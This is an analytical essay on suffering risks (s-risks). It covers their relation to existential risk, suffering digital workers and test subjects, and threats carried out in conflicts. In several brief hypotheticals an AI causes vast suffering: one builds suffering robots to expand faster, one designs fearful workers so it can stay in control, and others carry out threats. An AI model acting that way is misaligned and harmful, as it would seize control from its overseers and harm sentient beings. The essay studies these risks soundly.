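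Greaves also warns that those definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction would be enormously bad, and the formula above shows why. Suppose a pessimist expects the future to be worth $-100$, extinction is worth 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then $-90$. Helping someone across the road makes no difference to the future, so the left-hand side is 0, which is greater than $-90$, and the event qualifies as an existential catastrophe. An event that *improves* the future from $-100$ to $-20$ also qualifies. Painless extinction doesn't, because the left-hand side is then $-100$. Greaves says that people with such views would need a benchmark other than extinction and leaves open what it should be, but thinks they would probably still want to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

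A person can reach the same position without starting from suffering-focused ethics. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, and notes that many of us find it hard to imagine a future so much better that it would be worth a large risk of extinction. This suggests that goodness has an upper limit and that the utopia is close to it. Badness does not seem to have such a limit. If a hell used the whole solar system, and a gamble would either end it painlessly or make it ten times as large, it seems plausible to take the gamble only if the chance of the larger hell were below 10%. That is the right cut-off if a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad.

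If goodness is limited and badness isn't, the worst possible future could be around $10^{22}$ times as bad as utopia is good, because there are about $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. Anyone who gave that future a probability of more than one in $10^{22}$ would have to conclude that human survival was bad in expectation. The paper treats this as a problem for the view that goodness has a limit, but someone who accepted the view would draw roughly the same diagram as a person with a very high exchange rate.

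### Fates worse than death

The term "hyperexistential risk" refers to risks of outcomes worse than extinction. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* applies it to any artificial general intelligence whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The paperclips stand for any worthless result that a powerful AI might pursue. A definition by ignoranceprior and colleagues doesn't mention AI and covers any risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale.

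Daniel's phrase "the worst existential risks" describes hyperexistential risks better than s-risks. If extinction is an existential catastrophe, then so is anything worse, at least if it is permanent. But s-risks, unlike hyperexistential risks, need not involve anything worse than extinction. For someone with an exchange rate of 1, the one-quarter universe is much better than extinction, so it is not a hyperexistential risk, though it is still an s-risk.

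The terms also differ in how they apply to a universe of mildly unhappy minds. With enough minds, the total suffering would be astronomical, so this universe is an s-risk under any definition that doesn't require the suffering to be severe. But it may not be a fate worse than death, because most people would rather be mildly unhappy than dead. That depends on whether the minds' lives are still worth living. If they are, perhaps because the minds have friends and projects, the universe is better than an empty one. If each life is slightly worse than no life at all, anyone who simply adds up well-being has to conclude that the universe is vastly worse than extinction.

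ignoranceprior and colleagues avoid the problem by defining s-risks as risks of *intense* suffering. They say that all s-risks are then arguably hyperexistential, because a universe filled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death. That works for a universe with nothing else in it, but not for the one-quarter universe, where the suffering is just as severe. They are less sure whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk. A future could be worse than extinction for reasons other than suffering, at least on views that treat things like injustice as bad in themselves.

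Yudkowsky also has a narrower set of causes in mind. He thinks most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill us, and that a hyperexistential catastrophe requires an AI that singles out particularly terrible outcomes. Using the paperclip universe as the standard of comparison assumes that it contains no suffering. Daniel, however, uses the same paperclip-making AI as an example of an s-risk, because it might run sentient simulations or worker programs to make its paperclips. If those minds suffer badly enough, the paperclip universe is worse than death.

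### Recent usage

Writers in 2025 and 2026 haven't settled on one view. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, hold the subset view and call s-risks "a special class of existential risks". They define existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and contrast extinction, which ends all experience, with s-risks, which fill the future with terrible experiences. They don't discuss futures that contain both a great deal of happiness and a great deal of suffering. One of their sources for s-risks is the essay in which Althaus and Gloor argue for keeping s-risks and existential risks as separate categories.

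Other recent work leaves suffering out of its categories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three existential endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity forever loses its influence over the future. Under these definitions, disempowered humans might even be prosperous. If an AI seized control and created vast suffering, the outcome would count as disempowerment because the AI had seized control. If humans stayed in charge and filled a quarter of the universe with miserable digital minds, none of the endpoints would clearly apply, unless one regarded the result as a collapse of civilisation.

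*Beyond Existential Risk* criticises the habit of sorting futures into two groups, one nearly worthless and one extremely good. Its main concern is with futures in between, but the two groups also leave no room for futures far below zero. The same gap appears in a formula that the paper uses to divide up the effect of an action:

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

Here $P$ is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and $K$ is the expected value of the future if we do avoid one. The subscript $x$ stands for taking the action and $b$ for doing nothing useful. The formula is complete only if the future after an existential catastrophe is worth exactly zero. If it is worth $L$ on average, and the action can change $L$, there is an additional term:

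$$(1 - P_x)(L_x - L_b).$$

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% probability and would leave a future worth $-50$, on a scale where utopia is worth 100. An action that made the catastrophe end in an empty universe instead would add $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ units of expected value. The original formula would assign it no value, because it wouldn't change the probability of an existential catastrophe or the value of a future without one. Elsewhere, though, the paper acknowledges that the best action might be to make very bad futures less bad.

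### One category or two

The missing term is a good reason to keep "suffering risk" and "existential risk" distinct. If "existential catastrophe" includes both an empty universe and a universe of torment, a single probability for it can hide the difference that matters most to many people. Many readers also take "existential risk" to mean extinction, and would be surprised to learn that a future could carry an enormous existential risk even if nobody expected humans to die out.

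The subset view is more useful for introducing the subject. Someone who already worries about permanent losses on a cosmic scale doesn't need much persuading to worry about permanent torment on the same scale. The subset view also discourages people from seeing s-risks and existential risks as competing concerns, and Daniel ended the talk by asking the two groups to cooperate. But it requires newcomers to accept a claim that is true only under certain values. Someone who introduces the subject with the overlap view can still say that many s-risks are existential.

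Treating suffering risks and existential risks as completely separate is also a mistake. Althaus and Gloor describe existential risks as risks of "mere" extinction or failed potential, but a universe consisting entirely of torment is clearly an example of failed potential. Excluding it from existential risks would require changing the definition that Bostrom and Ord use.

For most values, then, the overlap view is the most accurate, and it affects how probabilities should be added. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe, a 2% chance of a suffering catastrophe, and a 1.5% chance of an outcome that is both. The chance of at least one is 5.5%. Someone who treated the categories as separate would add the first two figures and get 7%, while someone who treated every suffering catastrophe as existential would say 5% and miss the 0.5% chance that humanity fulfils most of its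 potential and an astronomical number of beings suffer anyway.

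## Suffering workers and test subjects: harm as a side effect

The most widely used classification of s-risks, which Baumann published in 2018 and updated in 2022, sorts them by what would cause the suffering. DiGiovanni's division of s-risks into incidental (side effects), agential (intended harm) and natural (no agent involved) comes from this classification.

One example covers most of what people mean by incidental suffering risks. Imagine a civilisation that runs $10^{15}$ sentient digital workers because they are the cheapest labour available, and tests its plans on huge numbers of simulated people. Many of the workers and test subjects suffer badly, though nobody in charge wants them to.

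The number of such minds could grow quickly once the first exists. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts, and the median respondent expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans within ten years of the first one. A trillion is a thousandth of the imagined workforce. The respondents disagreed about whether digital minds' lives in that first decade would be better or worse than not existing.

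### Why nobody stops it

According to Baumann, an incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching a goal creates a lot of suffering without anyone trying to cause suffering "per se". Baumann says the agents may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may prefer a method without it but be unwilling to pay the extra cost.

Let $c$ be the extra cost of the painless method and $w$ the most that those in charge would pay to avoid the suffering. The suffering continues as long as

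$$c > w.$$

For indifferent agents, $w$ is zero, so they switch to the painless method only if it is cheaper. Reluctant agents switch once the extra cost is low enough. Until then, both groups behave the same way, and their victims are equally badly off.

Neither motive involves ill will. Factory farming came about through economic incentives and new technology, and Baumann concludes that "technological capacity plus indifference" is enough to cause enormous suffering. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (West, 2017) gives an example. Farmers used to have to let chickens outside some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiencies. Vitamin research was presumably not meant to harm chickens, but once people learned to synthesise vitamins, farmers could keep the birds indoors for their entire lives.

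Even an agent that cares about suffering could cause an incidental s-risk. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligent AI with classical utilitarian goals that wants to settle space as fast as possible. They cite Bostrom's estimate that $10^{14}$ potential lives are lost for each second of delay. If designing robots that don't suffer took an extra year, about $3 \times 10^{21}$ potential lives would be lost, and the AI might decide to build robots that suffer instead.

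Baumann's two motives, indifference and unwillingness to make the sacrifices needed to prevent suffering, leave out ignorance. Grey and Segerie mention that a future civilisation testing theories of consciousness could inadvertently create millions of suffering beings. If the researchers would gladly have made sacrifices to prevent this, neither motive applies. The owners of voiceless digital minds may likewise sincerely believe that those minds feel nothing. These cases clearly belong in the incidental category, and they fit DiGiovanni's wording, which requires only that the agents "were not trying to cause large amounts of suffering". It seems best to treat Baumann's list of motives as incomplete.

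### Work, research and entertainment

Baumann groups incidental s-risks by what the agents are trying to get, starting with economic production. The precedent is factory farming, and DiGiovanni adds slavery, which people tolerated because they gave its victims too little moral consideration. In the future, astronomical numbers of digital beings might have to do the computational work of an intergalactic civilisation.

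Whether the workers would suffer depends partly on what kind of mind is most productive. Sotala and Gloor quote a passage in which Bostrom imagines a worker running on a steep treadmill, whose next break is 49 years away and will also be its death. Bostrom suggests that anxious or unhappy minds might work best. The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic and expects emulated brains to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's view relies on economic pressure and well-being happening to coincide.

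They also describe how the workers could end up with only negative emotions. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson hypothesized that negative emotions trigger fairly specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, whereas positive emotions encourage open-ended activities like play, which build up skills and friendships. An AI trying to stay in control might find the specific responses useful and have no reason to let its workers build up resources of their own, so it might design them to feel fear but not happiness.

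The next goal on Baumann's list is information. The precedents are animal experiments and, in DiGiovanni's account, experiments on people without their consent. An advanced AI might simulate people to study human psychology or to predict what other agents will do. Bostrom calls this "mind crime" if the simulated people are conscious and the AI mistreats them or destroys them afterwards.

DiGiovanni gives a larger example. Suppose a civilisation wants to know what kinds of aliens it might meet, so that it can avoid harmful encounters. It simulates the evolution of many forms of life in great detail, and many generations of simulated animals starve or get eaten. The civilisation could intervene, but that would take effort and make the simulation less accurate.

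The remaining goal Baumann discusses is entertainment, with gladiator fights and public executions as precedents. Violent films and video games have no victims because their characters are fictional, but they would if the characters were sentient. Sotala and Gloor point out that a player of an ordinary computer game may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If each year ten billion people each killed a thousand sentient characters, there would be $10^{13}$ victims, more than a hundred times the number of land animals that people now kill for food annually. Designers were already using reinforcement learning to control game characters in 2014, when Tomasik wrote about the ethics of doing so.

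Profit, knowledge and fun aren't the only goals that could lead to incidental s-risks. People who value nature for its own sake might spread wild animals to other planets, and DiGiovanni and Baumann both class this risk as incidental.

### What a painless worker costs

DiGiovanni argues that the s-risk from digital workers depends on how hard it is to design minds that do the work with little or no suffering. If it is very easy, an s-risk from this cause is "unlikely by default", but if it is difficult, some agents may not have enough reason to make the effort.

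This makes sense if most people care about suffering, but only a little. West observes that a few shoppers deliberately choose chocolate produced without slavery, while no comparable group prefers chocolate made by slaves. In the inequality above, $w$ is typically small but positive. People with mild goodwill choose the painless method when it costs almost nothing extra, but not when it doubles the cost.

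West argues that the cost of avoiding suffering will tend to fall, and may even become negative. People are "generally not evil, just lazy", so they cause suffering only when that is the easiest way to get what they want. Cars and trucks have replaced mules, and industrial machinery reduced the demand for slave labour. Meat grown from cells may eventually be cheaper than meat from animals. If the most efficient methods don't involve suffering, even indifferent people will choose them.

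The main objection comes from Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*. Machines replaced mules because mules had physical limitations, and would have replaced them just as quickly if mules had felt nothing. Digital workers wouldn't have the same limitations, so Buhler considers the historical trend irrelevant to them.

West replied with the example of quicksort, a fast way to sort a list, which presumably involves no suffering. A program that suffered while sorting would probably be slower. West didn't know whether this extends to more complicated tasks, but thought it would be surprising if anyone were more than 90% confident that it doesn't. Buhler was sympathetic to the idea that suffering is an inefficient way to motivate a program, but pointed out that it might be useful for other things, such as experiments that require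 sentient subjects. West had already become more worried about useful suffering, and had suggested that the most efficient paperclip-making AI might be one that is "really sad about the lack of paperclips".

Buhler seems right that the examples of mules and slaves show very little about digital minds, so they leave open whether painless workers would be expensive. The answer may differ between workers and test subjects. If a worker can be made to feel nothing and still do the work, the engineer loses nothing. But someone studying how a frightened crowd behaves may need simulated people who are actually frightened, in which case no painless version would answer the question.

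Even a small extra cost can matter when agents compete. Suppose one firm uses suffering workers and grows by 10% a year, while its rival pays for painless ones and grows by 9%. If they start at the same size, the first firm will be nearly a hundred times as large after 500 years. The humane firm might avoid falling behind if a law required both firms to use painless workers.

The total suffering could be astronomical even if all but a very few people chose the painless method, because the universe has room for so much computing. A commenter on West's post imagined people who want to play a historical or fantasy character in a realistic world, and the easiest way to give them that might be to simulate conscious characters.

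### When the suffering is useful

DiGiovanni calls incidental suffering a "side effect", and Rozas, reviewing Baumann's book, calls it an "unwanted result". Both descriptions fit factory farming well. A hen's misery doesn't help produce eggs, and a hen that had the same physical needs but felt nothing would be just as profitable. The descriptions fit several of the other examples less well.

Because evolution uses pain as a training signal, Baumann suggests that artificial minds might also learn more efficiently from negative rewards. If those rewards hurt, the pain would be a means of teaching the worker rather than a by-product.

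DiGiovanni describes the suffering that slaveholders caused as generally unintentional, but makes an exception for corporal punishment. A slaveholder who whips a worker to speed up the harvest and an engineer who uses pain to speed up a program are doing much the same thing. If the whipping is intentional harm, then so is the training signal, provided the engineer knows that it hurts. DiGiovanni also classifies s-risks as agential when creating suffering is an *instrumental* goal for an AI, which seems to include deliberate training by pain. Under Baumann's "per se" wording, however, both the whipping and the training signal can count as incidental, because nobody wants the pain for its own sake.

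Nobody knows which part of a learning process would cause suffering, and in some tasks a programmer can make every reward positive without changing what the program learns to do. The suffering might therefore be a side effect that contributes nothing to the learning, in which case it might be easy to remove.

Entertainment is a more serious problem for the category. Baumann and 80,000 Hours list violent entertainment under incidental s-risks, while Sotala and Gloor discuss gladiator fights and games with sentient characters under cruelty and sadism. The right classification depends on the audience. Someone who would enjoy a game just as much with unfeeling characters isn't looking for suffering. But a spectator who would feel cheated on learning that the pain was fake wants suffering, which is hard to distinguish from the sadism that Baumann treats as agential.

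| Case | What the suffering contributes | Would an equally cheap painless version satisfy the agents? | Is "side effect" accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens in cages | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated evolution | Possibly accuracy | Only if it were equally accurate | Partly |
| Pain as a training signal | Better learning | Yes, if the worker learned as well | No, the pain is a means |
| Game with sentient characters | Nothing, for most players | Yes | Yes |
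| Fights that people watch for the real pain | The attraction itself | No | No, the pain is wanted |

One event can also fall into two categories. The suffering in a fight is incidental for a promoter who cares only about ticket sales and would stage a painless fight if it sold as well, but agential for a crowd that comes to see pain.

The painless-version column gives a better boundary than the phrase "side effect". It groups training signals with factory farms, which seems sensible because better technology could end either, and it excludes the bloodthirsty audience. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "incidental", since someone may be inflicting the pain deliberately.

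80,000 Hours lists "indifference to other groups" among the causes of *agential* s-risks, whereas Baumann considers indifference a typical motive behind incidental ones. If indifference made an s-risk agential, a factory farm would be agential when its customers felt nothing for the animals and incidental when they felt slightly guilty. Baumann's version is more useful because it doesn't treat a lack of concern as a desire to harm.

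### Other ways to divide s-risks

Apart from the borderline cases above, every case seems to fit at least one of the three mechanisms if we define them by whether a powerful agent brought about the suffering and, if so, whether the agent wanted to cause harm. Baumann doesn't explicitly claim that the three are exhaustive, but introduces natural s-risks because the other two kinds "do not capture all possible scenarios". The kinds can also overlap. For example, a company could run a digital workforce for profit and employ a few sadistic overseers, so that some of the suffering was incidental and some agential.

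One of Baumann's other divisions separates known s-risks, which we can already imagine, from unknown ones. A medieval scholar could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, and we may be equally unable to anticipate what future agents will want or how they will pursue it. The division is mainly a reminder that any list of scenarios is incomplete. Unknown s-risks can have any of the three mechanisms. If a future civilisation needed vast numbers of sentient minds for some purpose that nobody has thought of, that would be an unknown incidental s-risk.

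Dividing s-risks by victim helps show whose suffering people are likely to overlook. The digital workforce is an s-risk to artificial minds, but a civilisation could also exploit humans or animals for the same economic reasons.

Baumann also distinguishes influenceable s-risks, which somebody could in principle prevent, from those that nobody could. An s-risk counts as influenceable even if preventing it would be extremely difficult in practice. Like the relative threshold's restriction to action-relevant suffering, this category excludes whatever happens in regions that the expansion of the universe has put permanently out of reach. Baumann adds in a footnote that some decision theories make this boundary uncertain. If distant agents reason as we do, our choices may be correlated with theirs, and on those theories we might affect what happens in places that no signal from us can reach.

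Another possible division is between action and omission. An AI-generated abstract of Baumann's article, in an online catalogue, lists "s-risks by action and omission", but neither the current article nor Rozas's summary of the book has such a division. It may come from the 2018 version of the article or be an AI fabrication. The distinction would still be useful for people who think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A company that creates suffering workers is responsible for an action, while a government that could free them and doesn't is responsible for an omission. Sorting by mechanism alone puts both kinds of responsibility under "incidental".

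### The trouble with vivid examples

Baumann warns that all of the article's examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. People tend to treat examples that come easily to mind as more typical than they are, which psychologists call availability bias. To counteract this, Baumann describes many scenarios, none in detail.

The digital workforce is an example to be wary of. It resembles slavery and factory farming, which makes it memorable and is probably why people thought of it. An s-risk with no historical precedent would be harder to think of, but not necessarily less likely.

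Brief examples can also hide problems with classification. In a list, "negative reward signals" looks like an ordinary incidental case, and readers have to work through how the training would go before they see that the pain might be a means rather than a side effect. Detailed cases help test where the categories begin and end, but they are poor evidence of how much future suffering each category would contain.

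## Threats carried out in a conflict: intended harm and its limits

Baumann calls an s-risk agential when an agent "actively and intentionally wants to cause harm". Sadists enjoy inflicting pain, people who hate another group may try to hurt it as much as they can, and people who want revenge may punish wrongdoers with extraordinary cruelty. Baumann also includes threats. In an escalating war, one side might threaten to bring about something terrible to make the other yield.

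According to DiGiovanni, few people want to increase suffering indiscriminately, but many feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to reform or deter them. DiGiovanni also reports that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a manipulative, calculating character), so people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at gaining power.

Threats fit the definition less well than the other sources do. Suppose two civilisations claim the same group of stars. One is indifferent to suffering but knows that its rival cares a great deal about it. It threatens to create $10^{15}$ digital minds in torment unless the rival withdraws. The rival refuses, and the first civilisation carries out the threat. It creates the suffering deliberately, but it would have preferred the rival to give in.

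If the rival had given in, there would have been an s-risk but no suffering catastrophe. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), Baumann likewise distinguishes making a threat from carrying it out, and calls threats "an important form of agential s-risks".

The word "agential" has a different meaning in research on existential risk. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* uses "agential risk" for cases where someone willing to destroy the world acquires the technology to do it. The chapter lists four goals such people might have, from killing a large part of humanity to causing extinction, and none of them is to cause suffering as such. It also separates an agent's aims from its motives. By that distinction, the civilisation that carries out its threat aims to make minds suffer, but its motive is to get the stars.

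### Four relations to suffering

An agent that causes suffering may want it for its own sake, intend it as a means to something else, foresee it and go ahead anyway, or not foresee it at all. Jeremy Bentham distinguished the same four possibilities in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He illustrates them by imagining different states of mind Sir Walter Tyrrel could have had when he shot and killed King William II of England while they were hunting.

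| Relation to the harm | Bentham's term | What Tyrrel was thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted for itself | Ultimately intentional | Tyrrel hated the king and wanted him dead |
| Intended as a means | Mediately intentional | Tyrrel wanted to rob the king's body |
| Foreseen and accepted | Obliquely intentional | Tyrrel was aiming at a stag, but saw that the arrow was as likely to kill the king |
| Unforeseen | Unintentional | The danger to the king never occurred to Tyrrel |

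Under Bentham's test, an agent wants something for itself if the prospect of it would be enough to make the agent act, even if nothing else followed. Someone who kills a king out of hatred wants the death for itself, but a robber who kills him for his money doesn't, because the death would be no use to the robber without the money.

Bentham calls three of the four "intentional", including the case where Tyrrel was aiming at the stag. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database of risks collected from other people's classifications, defines intent in the same way. It counts a risk as intentional if it comes from an "expected outcome" of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Farmers know that caged hens suffer, so by this standard the suffering on factory farms is intentional. DiGiovanni defines agential s-risks as those that an intelligent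 being "intentionally caused". A reader who took "intentionally" in Bentham's or Slattery's sense would have to move factory farming out of the incidental category, where DiGiovanni and Baumann both put it.

Moral philosophers usually draw the line one step further up, between harm caused as a means and harm caused as a side effect. This distinction comes from the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One intentionally kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while the other bombs a military target knowing, but not intending, that the same number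 of civilians will die.

A classification of s-risks can use this line without the moral claim attached to it. Under this line, a person can also regret a harm they intend. The encyclopedia's example is a dentist who apologetically probes a tooth and asks where it hurts. The dentist intends the pain as a means of finding the problem, but would be glad to find it some other way.

### A threat that has already failed

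On these definitions, a threat is a clear case of a means only until the target refuses. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a post on Baumann's website, gives a numerical example in which the threatener and the target each have 10,000 units of whatever they value if nothing happens. If the target gives in, the threatener has 11,000 and the target 9,000. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener has 9,500 and the target 0.

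Let $q$ be the probability that the target gives in, and suppose that the threatener always carries out the threat otherwise. Making the threat then pays on average if

$$1{,}000\,q - 500\,(1-q) > 0,$$

which is true whenever $q$ is above one third. With a 40% chance of success, the threatener gains 100 units on average and the target loses 6,400. So a threat can be worth making even if the threatener will probably have to carry it out.

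Once the target has refused, though, the threatener loses another 500 units by carrying out the threat and gets nothing from this target in return. *Research priorities for preventing threats* points out that if agents could predict each other perfectly, they would never carry out threats, because they would threaten only those who would give in. A commenter replied that a threatener might choose not to predict the target's response and commit to threatening regardless.

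*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, analyses this kind of intention in the context of nuclear war. In his example, a nation intends to retaliate if a rival destroys it, because only a sincere intention will deter the rival. The nation knows that retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill many millions of innocent people and might wipe out humanity. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want what it leads to, but the nation's reason for having this intention is entirely separate from any wish to act on it. Kavka calls such intentions "self-stultifying" because, if they work, the intended act never happens.

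Kavka's nation is defending itself, while the civilisation in the example is trying to take something from its rival, but both intentions have the same conditional structure. Harm that results from a conditional intention can still be intended. Kavka also describes a man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. If the neighbour did so and the man shot him, the shooting would not be an accident just because the plan had been conditional.

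The purpose of the suffering depends on why the threatener carries out the threat. If it wants other rivals to take its next threat seriously, the suffering is still a means to an end. If it built a machine to carry out the threat automatically and can't switch it off, the suffering no longer serves any purpose, because the plan it was part of has failed. If the threatener has become vengeful, it wants the suffering for its own sake.

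An agent that began with no interest in suffering could even become vengeful, and so come to want it, for good strategic reasons. Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate, because it sees that it would have conclusive reasons not to. An agent that wanted to threaten retaliation might therefore have to change its character first. Baumann mentions a defensive version, in which an agent comes to care intrinsically about punishing anyone who tries to extort it.

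### Where the published versions draw the line

Baumann's definitions of the agential and incidental kinds are not quite consistent. The incidental kind excludes only attempts to cause suffering "per se". If that means "for its own sake", the threat is incidental, because the civilisation uses suffering only as an efficient way to get the stars. But Baumann lists threats as agential.

"Per se" could instead mean "as such". On this reading, the threatener is trying to cause suffering as such, although for a further purpose, whereas a farmer is trying to produce eggs. This matches Baumann's classification of threats but conflicts with the classification of some experiments. Baumann counts "suffering that is instrumental for information gain" as incidental, but an experiment on the effects of severe pain requires researchers to cause that pain deliberately.

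DiGiovanni's agential category includes suffering that an agent seeks as a means to another goal. DiGiovanni adds that AIs in a conflict may create things their opponents hate "as a strategic tactic" without wanting the harm for itself. But DiGiovanni lists experiments on animals and unwilling people as incidental, and makes no exception for experiments that require pain.

80,000 Hours defines the agential kind more broadly than either, including indifference to other groups and "negative-sum strategic interactions", in which the parties lose more in total than they gain. A carried-out threat is one of these, since in the example above the two sides have 20,000 units between them if the target gives in and only 9,500 if it doesn't. But two fishing fleets that empty the same sea are also in a negative-sum interaction, though neither intends any harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification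 of large-scale harms from AI, separates indifference from intended harm. Its category of "willful indifference" covers companies that knowingly allow harm as a side effect of making money, while separate categories cover people who build an AI to hurt someone.

In 2017, the year before Baumann published the three kinds, Daniel used a different division, with three routes to a suffering catastrophe: evil intent, accident and conflict. Daniel argued that evil intent is only a tiny part of the problem, in reply to people who thought vast suffering was very unlikely because it would require someone evil.

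Daniel's example of the third route is Greta, the digital copy whom Matt subjects to months of solitary confinement to make her run a smart home. Matt doesn't value her suffering for itself, and he would presumably have stopped at once if she had agreed sooner. Her case is simpler than a carried-out threat because her suffering remains useful to Matt as pressure for as long as she resists. In the dispute over the stars, the suffering starts only after the threat has failed, and the victims are not the ones who refused.

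The table compares six cases. The two middle columns show whether each case counts as agential under a strict test, which requires the agent to want suffering for its own sake, and under a wider test, which also includes suffering sought as a means to another goal.

| Case | Relation to the suffering | Agential on the strict test? | Agential on the wider test? | Daniel's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
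| Sadist | Wanted for itself | Yes | Yes | Evil intent |
| Retributive punisher | Wanted for itself, if the victim deserves it | Yes | Yes | Evil intent, probably |
| Carried-out threat | Intended as a means when the agent commits to it | No, unless the agent has become vengeful | Yes | Conflict |
| Greta's confinement | Intended as a means | No | Yes | Conflict |
| Harmful experiment | A means if the pain is what the researchers are studying, otherwise foreseen | No | Only if they are studying the pain | Accident |
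| Factory farm | Foreseen by farmers, unforeseen by some customers | No | No | Accident, probably |

A retributive punisher sees suffering as part of justice rather than a means to it, and someone who wants a whole for its own sake also wants its parts. The second row is therefore accurate even if the punisher says the goal is justice, not suffering.

Daniel uses "accident" broadly, to include the paperclip-making AI, whose worker programs might learn from suffering as people learn not to touch a hot plate. The AI uses this suffering as a means, so it is an accident only from the point of view of the people who built the AI and never wanted it to do this. A classification by intention therefore has to specify whose intentions it means, since the same suffering can be deliberate for one agent and accidental for another.

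### The problem of closeness

Even when we know whose intentions matter, it can be hard to tell a means from a side effect. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the common worry that what looks like an intended harm may really be two closely connected effects, a neutral one that the agent intends and a harmful one that the agent merely foresees. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The civilisation could say that it intended only to produce convincing evidence of suffering, and that creating the minds was the easiest way to do so.

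The excuse has some merit, because a perfect fake would have served just as well. Matt can't use it, because his method depends on Greta's misery. If she had enjoyed being alone, the confinement would have achieved nothing. An engineer who trains a program with negative rewards is somewhere in between, since the signal might work just as well without the pain.

Warren Quinn proposed a way around this problem, which is also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his account, an agent exercises "direct agency" when it deliberately involves victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and that involvement harms them. This holds even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. By this definition, the civilisation that created the tormented minds is responsible for direct agency, because it clearly used them.

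By Quinn's definition, a hen on a factory farm is also a victim of direct agency, because the farmer keeps her in a cage to get her eggs and being in the cage harms her. Sentient digital workers and the subjects of every harmful experiment would count as victims of direct agency too. Quinn's distinction may be the right one for deciding what people may do to each other, but if it were used to separate agential from incidental s-risks, very few would count as incidental.

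Psychological research by Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a track worker. If they do it to save five people, the worker's death seems like a side effect. But many people would be inclined to call the death intentional if the trolley was diverted to save a rare wildflower, although the sequence of events is the same. Someone who is appalled by factory farming may likewise be more inclined to call the hens' suffering intentional than someone who isn't. The four relations are therefore safer to use than the word "intentional", because they depend on what the agent was trying to achieve and what it knew.

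### Would more suffering help?

None of this explains why Baumann and DiGiovanni classify a threat as agential and a painful experiment as incidental, when both can use suffering as a means. A better explanation is that the threatener gains from making the suffering worse. Baumann notes that a threatener might want to make the threat as big as possible to force the target to give in. Torment is useful to the threatener because the target can't bear to let it happen, so more torment makes a stronger threat. A researcher who needs a certain level of pain has no use for more, which might even spoil the results, and a farmer gains nothing from making a hen more miserable than the cage already does.

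This test groups the sadist with the threatener. It also puts Matt in that group until Greta gives in, and the retributive punisher until the punishment fits the crime. The experiment and the farm go in the other group. This division matches the published lists more closely than either test in the table does. It also matters for the victims' prospects, because an agent that benefits from suffering has a reason to look for the worst kind it can create.

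The threatener's attitude is still very different from the sadist's, and Baumann's proposal for deflecting threats depends on this difference. For example, Alice, who fears death threats, changes her goals so that she cares even more about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about avoiding death. If Bob wants her money, he should now threaten to make the sphere. An extortionist might well accept this substitute, but a sadist would have no interest in it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea, in which an AI agent cares about preventing someone from burning money.

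The test is difficult to apply when a trade turns into a threat. Imagine a company that runs a trillion suffering digital workers at a profit, and offers to switch them off if a charity pays for the lost income. This is a trade, and the suffering is incidental. A few years later the work is no longer profitable, but the company keeps the workers running because it hopes the charity will pay. The workers suffer as before, but their suffering is now a way to extract money, and the company would benefit from making it worse. An outsider who couldn't see the accounts might not notice the change. Baumann says in the same post that distinguishing threats from mutually beneficial trade is quite difficult.

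### Markets and wars

Each case so far has had one agent with one set of intentions. Critch and Russell begin their classification by asking whether a unified group was behind the technology. They point out that if several AI systems interact and their makers had different objectives, the makers may have no common intention. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that no one had planned and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.

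Factory farming is partly like this. A farmer foresees the animals' suffering, a supermarket buyer may prefer not to think about it, and some shoppers don't know about it. The suffering is still incidental rather than natural, even though no single agent is in charge of the market.

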